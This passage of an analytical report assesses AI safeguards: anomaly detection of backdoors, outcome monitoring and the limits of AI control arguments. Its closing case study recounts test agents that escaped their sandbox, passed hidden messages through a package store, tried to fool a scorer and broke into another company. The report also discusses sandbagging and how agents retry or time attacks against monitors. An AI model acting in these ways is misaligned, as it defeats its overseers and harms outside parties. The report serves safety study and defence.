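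Some of the detectors had no anomalous, Bob-like examples to learn from before the test. The best of these averaged an AUROC of 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama. Results varied widely by task, with the average across all detectors around 0.9 for multiplication but close to 0.5 for judging whether a text was positive or negative. Johnston and colleagues found no detector that worked across all models and tasks, and they think the methods need to improve before anyone relies on them when the stakes are high.

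Different detectors also tended to fail on the same tasks. The scores of two methods that used the model's activations had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers, so running both would probably catch little that one alone would miss.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) reports better results with a different approach. The method makes many copies of a model with slightly altered weights, then records how well each copy predicts the correct answers to a set of trusted examples and the original model's answer to a new input. If the new input relies on the same internal processes as the trusted examples, the two measurements should rise and fall together across the copies. If they don't, the method flags the input.

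Anomaly detection worked very well on backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. The AUROC was at least 0.98 for every type of language-model backdoor that Keenan and colleagues tested, even when an attacker had disguised the model's internal activity. The method needs no information about the type of anomaly. In theory, it should detect backdoors because a backdoor must not disturb the model's normal performance and so tends to depend on parts of the model that normal tasks hardly use.

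The researchers planted the anomalies in both of these experiments, so we don't know whether the methods would detect misbehaviour that arose by itself. Keenan and colleagues use backdoors as a substitute because they can't reliably obtain models that reason deceptively of their own accord. Such a model might plan a theft with the same internal processes it uses to plan a software project, in which case there might be no unusual process to find.

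### Unusual work and ordinary-looking harm

An anomaly detector can at best find what is unusual, and most unusual behaviour is harmless. For example, an agent preparing a company's annual accounts may read thousands of files that it doesn't open for the rest of the year. In Abbasi and colleagues' tests, one detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs but 38.7% of hard negatives, which are harmless runs that are easily mistaken for harmful ones. A company whose agents often do odd but legitimate work could therefore have far more false alarms than a test on routine work would predict.

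The problem is worse for a general-purpose agent, which may write code, book flights and summarise contracts. A definition of normal behaviour broad enough to cover all these tasks would also cover many harmful actions, while a narrower one would cause constant false alarms. Limiting permissions helps because an agent that can use only four tools has a much narrower range of normal behaviour than one that can run any program. Anomaly detection is therefore likely to work best on agents already restricted by least privilege.

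Normal behaviour changes over time, so a detector has to update its baseline. Suppose it raises an alarm when an agent sends 50% more data than its baseline, and each day moves the baseline a tenth of the way towards that day's figure. An agent that always sends 40% more than the baseline never triggers the alarm, but it raises the baseline by 4% a day. After 60 days, it can send about ten times as much as it did at the start. Axelsson warned of attackers who train a detector to treat their activity as normal. The same thing could happen without an attacker, as staff gradually give an agent more to do. The company could freeze the baseline, but then every legitimate change in the agent's work would look suspicious. A fixed cap on outgoing data avoids both problems because it doesn't depend on the agent's past behaviour.

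Some harms consist entirely of ordinary-looking actions. Of the 12 attacks that *DriftNet* missed, 11 hid one or two corrupted steps in an otherwise normal run. The shutdown command in the water company's case is a single routine step. Adding features can help. For example, if the data also recorded whether an engineer had scheduled maintenance for that day, a shutdown with none scheduled would stand out. But to choose that feature, the engineers would have to realise that an unscheduled shutdown could be harmful, even if they didn't know how one might happen.

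## Can monitoring for outcomes work in time?

If the water company's engineers know that an unscheduled shutdown would be harmful, they can watch for the shutdown itself. The pressure in the town's water main will fall whether the cause is malware, a found password or a storm that cuts the power. Outcome-based monitoring means watching for harmful end states, or early signs of them, instead of particular methods. It needs a stated harm (the taps run dry), a sensor for the harm or an early sign of it (a pressure gauge), and a response (an engineer drives to the station and restarts the pumps by hand).

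It works only if the response finishes in time:

time to detect + time to respond < time until the harm is irreversible

Suppose a full water tank can supply a town for ten hours after the pumps stop. A gauge triggers an alarm within ten minutes and an engineer needs two hours to restart the pumps, so nobody loses water. But if the shutdown also burned out the motors, and new ones took three weeks to arrive, the town would run out of water however prompt the alarm.

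Many harms also grow while people respond. If a harm doubles every three days and the response takes nine days, it doubles three times after detection and ends up eight times as large. With the same doubling and response times, if a city could no longer contain a disease once 1% of its people had caught it, monitoring would have to detect it by the time 0.125% had. In general, a harm with a doubling time of *d* days grows by a factor of 2^(*r*/*d*) during a response of *r* days.

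### Sequencing wastewater and patient samples

Disease surveillance is a good test of the idea because a dangerous virus would spread through people whether it came from nature, a laboratory accident or someone with an AI system's help. Most wastewater tests look for a short piece of genetic code from one listed pathogen. Untargeted metagenomic sequencing instead reads fragments of whatever genetic material is in the sample, and software compares these "reads" with known genomes.

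A targeted test can fail when the pathogen changes. *Genotype-Specific Detection of Measles Virus Using Wastewater Surveillance* (Pray, Roguet and colleagues, 2026) describes two unrelated measles cases in Wisconsin in February 2026. The state's standard wastewater test detected one patient's virus shortly before officials learned of the case. It missed the other patient's virus in all eight samples from the local treatment plant because a mutation had altered the part of the genome that the test targets. Fewer than 2% of the available sequences of that strain contained the mutation when the test was developed, but 75% did in the months after its release. Untargeted sequencing and a different targeted test both found the virus, but staff tried them only because they already knew about the patient.

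The main difficulty with untargeted sequencing is that human viruses make up a tiny share of the genetic material in sewage. In *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues (2025) combined data from earlier studies with estimates of how many local people had been infected. They estimated that in a week when 1% of people caught the virus that causes COVID-19, it would account for between one sequencing read in four million and one in 2.6 billion, depending on the study. They also calculated the yearly cost of monitoring one site if an alarm requires 100 reads.

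| Virus and method | Cost to detect it by the time 1% have been infected | Cost to detect it by the time 0.01% have been infected |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to norovirus, untargeted | $52,200 to $141,000 | $141,000 to $5.91 million |
| Similar to the COVID-19 virus, untargeted | $144,000 to $11.8 million | $1.98 million to over $1 billion |
| Similar to the COVID-19 virus, with enrichment | $69,100 to $101,000 | $69,100 to $287,000 |

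In a city of a million people, detection at 0.01% infected means detection at 100 infections. If infections double every three days and the response takes nine days, those 100 infections would grow to 800. With detection at 1%, they would grow from 10,000 to 80,000.

Enrichment, in which laboratory staff use chemical probes to pull out particular viruses, is much cheaper, but it again relies on a list of viruses to look for. Grimm and colleagues warn that it may make unexpected viruses harder to find. The probes they studied did not target norovirus, and its share of sequencing reads, adjusted for infection rates, fell fivefold in one study and rose 25-fold in another.

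The estimates rest on wastewater from a few places, and more recent sequencing has sometimes done far better. *Detection of a Single Measles Infection Using Untargeted Ultra-Deep Metagenomic Sequencing* (Poretsky, Dhiman and colleagues, 2026) reports 43 measles reads among more than 900 million from a treatment plant near Chicago that serves over a million people. The reads almost certainly came from one sick child. This shows that the method can detect a single infection, but not how often it does. SecureBio (2026), a nonprofit that works on the same sequencing network, reports 21 further measles detections and notes that nobody has counted the infections the network missed.

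Speed is a bigger weakness. The Chicago sample dates from 14 September 2025, and the data arrived on 3 October, 19 days later. By then the local health department already knew about the child. SecureBio reports that the network's fastest time from sample to notification is now seven days, and it hopes to reach five and eventually three. For a disease that doubles every three days, the rate that Grimm and Bradshaw (2024), in *Investigating the Sensitivity of Pooled Swab Sampling for Pathogen Early Detection*, also use, the delay matters a great deal:

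| Time from sample to alert | Growth before the alert | Growth by the end of a nine-day response |
|---|---|---|
| 19 days (the Chicago sample) | 81-fold | 645-fold |
| 7 days (the fastest so far) | 5-fold | 40-fold |
| 5 days (the next goal) | 3-fold | 25-fold |
| 3 days (the long-term goal) | 2-fold | 16-fold |

Wisconsin's targeted test took three days from sample to result. For a listed virus that the test recognises, it is cheaper and faster than untargeted sequencing, which is most useful as a second layer to detect what targeted tests miss.

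Limited coverage can also delay detection. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* (Justen, Rushford and colleagues, 2026) describes the network's first large data release, which covers 27 sites and 13 million people, or about 4% of Americans. A disease that starts elsewhere has time to spread before it reaches a monitored site. The Center for Health Security (2026) recommends restoring federal spending on genomic surveillance of all kinds to about $360 million a year, a level that used to support about 1,500 sites covering 45% of the population. Grimm's *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics* proposes a federal system for untargeted sequencing that would cost up to $100 million a year.

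Patient samples can fill some of the gaps. SecureBio's *Piloting a promising approach to pathogen early warning* says that some respiratory viruses are hard to find in sewage but easy to find in the noses of infected people. SecureBio had collected more than 16,000 nasal swabs in Boston by March 2026. Sequencing is less sensitive than targeted tests in patient samples too. *Unveiling pathogens and contaminants* (2026) reports that in blood plasma from a patient with chronic hepatitis E, sequencing detected the virus reliably at 1,000 international units per millilitre, but recovered a nearly complete genome only above about 50,000. It concludes that sequencing can't yet replace targeted tests for detection.

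The alarms are also less general than the sequencing. In *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning*, SecureBio says its software raises alerts for known pathogens of concern and for signs of genetic engineering. It once flagged an engineered virus that turned out to be a harmless product of vaccine research. Detecting the virus required no information about who had made it or how, but people still had to decide which patterns should trigger an alert and then work out whether the alert mattered. As the volume of data grew, reviewers risked having more flagged reads than they could handle, so SecureBio gave the clear-cut cases to AI models, which reduced the human workload by about 80%.

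### Monitoring by AI providers

An AI provider usually can't observe the final harm. If someone uses a chatbot's advice to build a weapon, they build it elsewhere, so the provider has to look for early signs in their requests and the model's answers. The Frontier Model Forum describes responses that increase with the severity of the threat. A provider may block an answer, end the session, ask a person to review it or, in severe cases, contact law enforcement. Automatic blocking can take effect before the user reads the answer. Human reviewers may judge ambiguous cases better, but they are slow, so they are more useful against projects that take months than ones that take an afternoon.

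Providers can observe much more of what their own agents do. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes a system in which GPT-5.4 Thinking examined agents' actions and written reasoning for conduct that conflicted with the user's intent or the company's rules. Over five months, the system covered tens of millions of agent runs and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none of the highest severity. That is at most about one moderate alert per 10,000 runs, few enough for people to investigate. The low number is encouraging only if the monitor rarely misses anything. The system also reviewed each session after it ended, which is soon enough to correct a bad code change but too late to stop an agent from deleting a database.

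OpenAI has since added layers, which its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists in order as activation probes (simple classifiers that look for patterns in a model's internal activity), a reviewer model, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. OpenAI says it aims for responders to intervene before an incident escalates.

Much of this monitoring relies on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. This reasoning can reveal a harmful intention before the model takes its first step. A reviewer looking for an intention to deceive the user doesn't need to know which files or passwords the plan involves. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's estimate that its current monitor, had it been running, would have alerted security staff more than a day before agents breached the AI company Hugging Face in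 July 2026.

A developer that relies on such monitoring therefore has to show that it runs everywhere it should. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators test this claim and five others from inside the company. Two of the others are that the monitors would detect an agent operating without authorisation and that the monitors themselves are trustworthy.

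The written reasoning also has to be informative. Henry distinguishes between reading what a model writes and reading what it computes, and the two can differ. If developers reward a model during training for reasoning that looks harmless, the model may learn to write such reasoning without becoming harmless in its behaviour. OpenAI tries to avoid grading reasoning in this way but found that it had accidentally done so for several models. It saw no clear loss of monitorability, although it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It expects that enough training pressure of this kind would make reasoning less useful to monitors.

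AISI is more worried about the trend in monitorability, which its *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that AISI's tests of unreleased models indicate that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. A safety case that depends on reading a model's reasoning therefore needs new evidence for each new model.

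Even perfectly informative reasoning would give no warning of a harm the model doesn't intend, such as the outage in the DeepMind reviewers' cloud scenario.

### Harms that leave enough time

Outcome-based monitoring suits harms that are visible, gradual and reversible.

| Harm | Available sensor | Time before it is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Pumps stop but are undamaged | Pressure gauge | Hours, while the tank empties |
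| A new virus spreads through a city | Wastewater sequencing, clinics | Perhaps weeks, depending on the doubling time |
| An agent pays the wrong suppliers | Bank statements | Days, if the bank can recall the payments |
| An agent deletes the only copy of a database | Error messages | None |
| An agent sends private records to a stranger | Network logs, if anyone checks them | None |
| A user acts on dangerous advice at home | None that the provider controls | Unknown |

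Seeing harm doesn't help if it happens too fast to stop. Everyone could see the CrowdStrike outage, and Knight Capital's staff had a display of completed trades while the firm lost an average of about $10 million a minute. Even if they had understood the display and stopped the trading in ten minutes, the firm would have lost about $100 million.

Developers can sometimes change which kind of harm they face. A backup makes a deleted database recoverable. Sending an update to 1% of computers first makes a sudden failure gradual. With that precaution, the CrowdStrike update would have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million, and engineers could have stopped it there. Limits on spending and data transfer also give people more time to respond, so monitoring is more reliable when combined with limits on permissions and resources. But no backup can make leaked records private again,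 and a provider that publishes a model's weights can't monitor what people do with their own copies.

Another way to gain time is to look for an earlier sign, but this makes the monitoring less general because engineers have to assume more about the route to failure. A gauge in the water main registers every kind of pump failure, whereas an alarm for logins to the pump controller would sound sooner but miss any failure that involves no login. Monitoring a model's written reasoning is attractive because it can reveal intention, an early sign that many routes share, although accidents involve no such intention.

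### Harms missing from the list

Monitoring for outcomes replaces a list of routes with a list of harms, which can also be incomplete. The Frontier Model Forum's survey of safeguards concentrates on three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and advanced autonomous behaviour. These are reasonable priorities for an industry body concerned with severe harm, but a provider that monitored only for these would not be checking whether, say, its model gave millions of people slightly bad medical advice. The harm to each person might be too small to notice, even if the total was large.

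Defenders of outcome-based monitoring can reply, largely correctly, that harms are much easier to list than routes. In the hospital example, hundreds of routes led to a single harm. Listing routes also requires people to anticipate what an ingenious attacker or AI system might devise, while listing harms mostly requires them to know what they want to protect. People have long experience of death, injury, theft and the loss of essential services.

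Forgetting a harm is more serious than forgetting one route to it, which still leaves safeguards against the other routes. If the harm itself is forgotten, there is no outcome monitoring for any route to it. People may also fail to recognise a slow change as a harm. In one of the DeepMind reviewers' scenarios, staff gradually stop checking an AI system's safety work until nobody understands that work. Each week looks much like the last, and the company may record the change as a rise in productivity.

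One possible remedy is to define bad outcomes by what people have authorised. AISI's primer says that effective monitoring can detect mistakes, unauthorised actions and strategies that nobody sanctioned. This definition covers many harms that no one has listed, because theft and sabotage are both unauthorised. It doesn't cover harm from an approved action, such as the change to the cloud service.

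Another remedy is to use very broad categories. "Any large loss of life" covers a nuclear accident, a new virus and events that nobody has imagined, so a short list of such categories could be nearly complete. But loss of life in general can be measured only after it happens. A country's total death count, for example, would eventually reflect almost any lethal harm. To get an earlier warning, a health agency has to look for something specific, such as a virus in sewage, which leaves out other causes of death.

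## What changes when the AI system itself may search for gaps?

Safeguards that work well against accidents can fail against an opponent, meaning a person or system that searches for gaps. A storm that cuts the power to the water company's pumps doesn't hide the falling pressure, but an AI system trying to stop the pumps might look for weaknesses in the gauge, the alarm and the people who answer it.

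Conventional safety engineering mostly deals with accidents. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that safety assurance usually covers harm from a system's intended use, not from hostile use. By contrast, *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) describes security engineering as a contest with attackers who try to invalidate the designers' assumptions, so failures occur even when engineers have followed the best practice at the time.

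Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, describe how the presence of an attacker affects risk estimates. Accidental failures follow fairly stable patterns, so engineers with enough data can estimate how often most kinds will happen. Attackers keep changing their methods, which makes past data a poor guide. A failure that would occur by accident once in a million times may occur every time if an attacker controls its trigger. Security engineers therefore prefer to plan for the worst case. Qi and colleagues add that a safeguard attackers can defeat may still prevent accidents.

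### Repeated tries against a 99% barrier

Suppose a barrier stops 99% of harmful actions. If a random fault causes one such action, it has a 1% chance of getting through, but an opponent can keep trying. If each try independently has the same 1% chance, the chance that at least one of *n* tries succeeds is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Tries | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 69 | 50% |
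| 300 | 95% |

The formula also applies to random faults. But a serious fault may happen only a few times a year, while a software agent could make 300 attempts in an afternoon.

In practice the tries are rarely independent. The barrier might always stop 99 of 100 kinds of action and never stop the hundredth. Repeating a blocked action would achieve nothing, but an opponent that tried each kind once would be certain to succeed within 100 tries (the formula for independent tries gives 63%). An opponent that already knew about the gap would need only one try. Alternatively, the 1% might be the chance that the barrier has any gap the opponent can find, in which case even a thousand tries would have at most a 1% chance of success.

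An opponent can also do research before it acts. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) imagine an attacker choosing between plan A, with a 30% chance of success, and plan B, with a 60% chance. Either plan would kill a million people if it succeeded and nothing had been done to defend against it. The defender can spend the whole budget defending against one plan, which would cut that plan's death toll by 900,000, or split the budget and cut the toll of either plan by 800,000.

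On these figures the attacker should choose B, so the defender should spend everything on B. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. There is a 40% chance that it won't, and the attacker will then switch to A. The expected number of lives saved becomes:

- defending only against B: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000
- dividing the budget: 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

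The defender's probabilities were correct, but the attacker acted on better information. Brown and Cox also point out that an attacker who has seen the defender's ranking of likely attacks can avoid those at the top. A developer's list of the most likely routes has the same weakness if the AI system can read it or guess its contents.

### What a control argument claims

An AI control argument is a case that safeguards would prevent serious harm even if the AI system were trying to cause it. The nonprofit Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* presents control as a line of defence alongside alignment, which aims to ensure that the system isn't scheming. A scheming system could then cause a catastrophe only if both failed.

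In a roadmap published in June, Google DeepMind (2026) compares an untrusted agent to a rogue employee who already has access to the office. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026), the company assumes for planning purposes that a powerful agent might try to evade oversight, copy a model out of the company or set up an unauthorised deployment.

To support a control argument, a developer has a red team play the system's part. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe tests in which the red team instructs or retrains the model to attempt a proxy task, and then observes how far it gets. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

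1. The safeguards used in the test will be in place whenever the system runs.
2. The testers tried to cause serious harm under those safeguards and failed.
3. The testers were at least as good as the system at finding ways to cause harm.
4. Therefore the system would also fail, even if it tried.

The first premise can stop being true after the test, for example if someone steals the model's weights. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) adds that human reviewers may become less vigilant after a long period without incidents.

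Much of the appeal of a control argument is that it assumes nothing about the system's motives. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. A control argument also seems to need no list of routes, since testers can try any they think of.

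If another AI system does the monitoring, its motives still matter. Clymer and colleagues point out that the developer must separately justify trusting the monitor, and Shah and colleagues warn that a misaligned monitor might choose not to report harmful actions.

### Where the threat list returns

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* describes control arguments as "a form of inability arguments" that takes safeguards into account. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) likewise groups them with arguments about capability. Like inability arguments, control arguments therefore assume that threat modelling has identified every unacceptable outcome and that the tests resemble realistic ways of reaching those outcomes.

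Suppose the water company asks testers to try to stop the pumps using the assistant's access, and they fail. Their failure doesn't show whether the assistant could leak customers' bank details, because nobody tested that. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, calls this a threat-model coverage gap. Testers who work within a fixed set of harms will miss any harm outside it, however thoroughly they search, and so will automated testers. In a current open-weight model, Gaikwad found that non-English prompts produced harms that English-language benchmarks missed. Gaikwad proposes recruiting evaluators who work in different settings from the developers.

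Shah and colleagues narrow the problem by focusing on catastrophic outcomes, but they still find it hard to define what counts as undesired. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a red team's make-up, its instructions, the number of rounds and the model's access to tools can significantly affect red-teaming results. If the water company tests its assistant without email access and later adds it, the company needs to test the assistant again.

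The third premise replaces the completeness premise. The developer now claims that the testers would have found any route the system could find, instead of claiming to have listed every route. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* proposes a procedure in which the testers suggest a way to cause harm, the safety team responds, and a judge decides whether the suggestion is serious and fair enough to test. Once the testers have no more suggestions that the judge accepts, the developer can deploy the system with any safeguards it added in response to the tests. But the testers may run out of ideas before the system would.

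Suppose that before the test a reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance that the system could get past the safeguards. If the testers then find no gaps, the reviewer can calculate how much to lower this estimate using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

| Chance that the testers would find a gap if the system could | Reviewer's estimate after they find nothing |
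|---|---|
| 90% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 10% | 18% |

With inventive testers, a clean result is strong evidence. With poor ones, the reviewer has learned almost nothing, even if they worked for months.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives general limits of this kind. A test is informative to the extent that its results would differ between a safe system and an unsafe one, so clean results are weak evidence against rare harms. If a system misbehaves in 1% of cases, 200 independent trials will all be clean only 13% of the time. If it misbehaves in one case in 10,000, that rises to 98%, close to the 100% expected from a system that never misbehaves.

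### Can testers stay ahead of the system?

Testers currently have several advantages over the AI system. They can try an attack, see why it failed and improve it, whereas a deployed system that tried the same would probably get caught. They may also know security details that the system does not, and they can use search engines and other AI systems. But *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* offers no reliable way to show that testers are more capable than the system, and leaves open whether they could be if the system were sufficiently capable.

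*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. Attempts to make the target break its rules succeeded far less often once the target was more capable than the attacker. This is only indirect evidence about control, because the attackers were trying to manipulate a model, not get past the safeguards around one. But it suggests that testers of fixed ability, such as humans, will find fewer weaknesses as models improve.

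Testers can have the system itself play the attacker, which gives them all of its abilities. But a system that is working against its operators might deliberately underperform in that role. The developer then needs further evidence that it isn't doing so, and in practice the argument is no longer independent of the system's motives.

Testers also need a reason to look hard. Employees who own shares in the company may be reluctant to find a serious flaw, because it can delay a release. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* suggests bringing in outsiders and paying testers more for finding larger flaws.

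Even skilled researchers can miss an attack that others soon discover. Shah and colleagues cite papers from a 2018 machine-learning conference that presented defences against images designed to fool image-recognition software. Within months, other researchers completely defeated six of seven such defences and partly defeated the seventh. Shah and colleagues conclude that tests of this kind are better at finding weaknesses than at guaranteeing safety.

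### A successor to inability arguments, or the same gap?

Supporters see control as the natural next step once an inability argument no longer works. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* advises against relying mainly on alignment arguments, because there is little agreement on how to make strong ones. Developers can at least test control measures now.

Sceptics reply that the system may still think of something that the assessor did not. Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Developers are cautious too. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Shah and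 colleagues expect that inability and control arguments will probably both be insufficient for highly capable systems.

The sceptics are right that a gap remains, but it is narrower for control testing than for inability arguments. An inability argument has to hold in every setting the system might realistically reach, while control testers examine one deployment, with known safeguards and better information than the system has. As long as the testers are more capable than the system, a determined search that finds no gap is better evidence than a threat list that nobody has tried to get around. This advantage shrinks as systems overtake their testers, which is when developers will most need the argument.

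Part of the disagreement is about the alternative to control. Redwood Research's *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control* acknowledges that it would be more cautious not to build or deploy very capable models that might be dangerously misaligned, but considers control much more politically achievable. Westover wants governments to restrict AI development now, before anyone has a mature way to assess the risk.

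### Limits on knowledge, access and tries

Developers can make the third premise easier to defend by restricting the information available to the system. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* recommends keeping the details of safeguards secret and preventing copies of the system from sharing information about them. This is difficult if agents help write the company's security software. Secrecy can also remove a deterrent because, as Brown and Cox note, credible information about strong defences may discourage an attacker.

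Restricting access leaves testers with fewer channels to search. Google DeepMind plans to widen agents' permissions gradually, based on their verified behaviour. But a hostile system might behave well until it had the access it needed, so a good record would be weak evidence that wider access was safe, and each increase would need new tests.

The number of tries depends largely on how often operators notice a failed one. Suppose each independent try succeeds with probability *p*, and operators have a probability *q* of noticing each failure and shutting the system down. If the system keeps trying until one of these happens, its chance of success is:

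p / (p + (1 − p)q)

If a barrier stops 99% of tries, the chance that a system gets through before operators catch it is 1% if they notice every failure, 2% if they notice half, 9% if they notice one in ten and 50% if they notice one in a hundred. The calculation assumes that once operators notice a failure, they stop every copy of the system before it can try again. A company that runs thousands of copies at once may face thousands of tries before anyone can respond to the first failure.

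A system that expects only one try also has a reason to wait for a good opportunity. Brown and Cox show that patient attackers succeed more often on average, because they act only when conditions are favourable. A success rate measured at random moments would therefore understate the danger, so testers should also be free to choose when to attack. Redwood Research gives its testers some of this freedom by letting them study the kinds of input the system will receive before they plan an attack.

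## How did general safeguards perform in the 2026 agent incidents?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI, Hugging Face and outside investigators have published accounts, so readers can check how each kind of safeguard performed against a route the defenders had not planned for.

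The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an agent can turn software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI ran each agent in a separate sandbox without direct internet access and let the agents install software through Artifactory, a package store that it hosted. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, these controls were meant to prevent unauthorised network traffic. The company had therefore identified the right danger, but it did not expect agents to leave messages for one another in the package store, pool what they learned and reach the internet through the store.

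*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack. The three investigators, from the evaluation group METR and from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They soon worked out how to generate the answers anyway, but they expected an automated scorer to check how they had found them. Hugging Face believed that the agents came to steal solutions, according to a summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. To list this route in advance, someone would have had to imagine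 hundreds of agents attacking another company to get around a check that OpenAI had never set up.

### Signals and responses

| Date in 2026 | Signal or event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | None that OpenAI reports |
| 27 June | A security tool flags agents scanning the internal network | Responders trace the activity to ExploitGym and the message board; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
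| 4–6 July | Heavy agent traffic brings down Artifactory, and responders find that someone has taken administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilds the store, removes a shared password and blocks the known weak points; tests resume on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board | None that OpenAI reports |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects the intrusion and cuts off access |
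| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data are affected |
| 19 July | A security tool flags unusual account activity inside OpenAI | Staff begin stopping the runs five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files | OpenAI informs Hugging Face, blocks ExploitGym and cuts network access |

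The June alert came two weeks before the agents first took data from Hugging Face. OpenAI doesn't explain why its on-call staff let the run continue. One likely reason is that agents in hacking tests normally scan networks, so the alert was easy to dismiss.

Information also didn't reach the people who needed it. One team saw the message board in May and responders saw it in June, but OpenAI says that when it repaired Artifactory in July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or understand why it mattered. They treated the problem as a compromised server, and the tests restarted the next day.

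OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the company "missed and failed to act on" several of them.

### How each safeguard did

| Safeguard | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on permissions and network access | Blocked direct connections but left an indirect one | Failed at first; cutting network access ended the attack |
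| Anomaly detection | Raised alerts on 27 June and 19 July; staff stopped the runs only after the second | Produced signals that staff connected late |
| Outcome-based monitoring | Caught the outage but not the harm to Hugging Face | Caught the company's own breach |
| Monitoring of agents' written reasoning | Not running for these tests | Not available to an outside victim |

The limits failed at the one exit that OpenAI had left open. On 9 July, its network controls blocked an agent's attempt to connect directly to the internet, but the agent then went through Artifactory, a second path across the boundary that OpenAI had overlooked.

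A stricter list of permissions might not have prevented the messages. Wijk and colleagues found that agents could post on the main board with only the minimum permissions needed to install software, because the names of the folders they created served as messages. Any agent allowed to install packages from the shared store could therefore communicate with every other agent using it.

OpenAI's repairs in early July blocked the weak points that agents had already used, and agents found another way out within about a day of the tests restarting. After 20 July, OpenAI closed entire channels instead. It blocked all outbound network access at first, and it removed Artifactory from the research environment even though many legitimate tasks used it.

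A configuration error gave a shared Hugging Face account full administrator rights, and one stolen password for that account gave access to several internal systems, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Least privilege would have removed those rights even if no one had foreseen an attack by AI agents.

A limit on how long agents can run might have helped too. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the message board. Many runs ended early on 12 July, including those of all the central coordinators of the attack whom Wijk and colleagues identified, and activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply. The investigators don't know why so many runs ended together. The agents had also failed to find what they were looking for, which may partly explain the drop in activity. Shorter runs would not have erased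 the messages, so later agents could still have read them.

### How Hugging Face detected the intrusion

Hugging Face was the first to recognise the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an anomaly-detection system that uses language models to separate real signals from daily noise in security records. The correlation of several signals flagged the intrusion, which no single signal had revealed.

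A simple calculation shows why correlation matters. Suppose an intrusion is under way on one day in 10,000, and each of several weak signals is ten times as likely on such a day as on an ordinary one. If the signals are independent, the chance that an intrusion is under way rises as follows:

| Signals seen on the same day | Chance of an intrusion |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 1% |
| 3 | 9% |
| 4 | 50% |
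| 5 | 91% |

An analyst who looks at each signal alone would be right to ignore all five. The gain from combining them is smaller in practice, because one harmless event, such as a software update, can set off several at once.

Hugging Face was late to connect the signs of the attack. SANS, a security training organisation, says that the early probes each fell below the threshold for escalation. According to noze's summary of Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), several security layers produced signals, but nobody raised their priority or put them together while the attack was running. This account is less flattering than the first disclosure, although both can be true if Hugging Face connected the signals near the end.

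The weekend timing probably didn't help. By noze's figures, the agents took about 12,700 recorded actions from 11 to 13 July, 91% of them on the Saturday and Sunday. Hugging Face announced the following Thursday that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". It has since changed its alerts so a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

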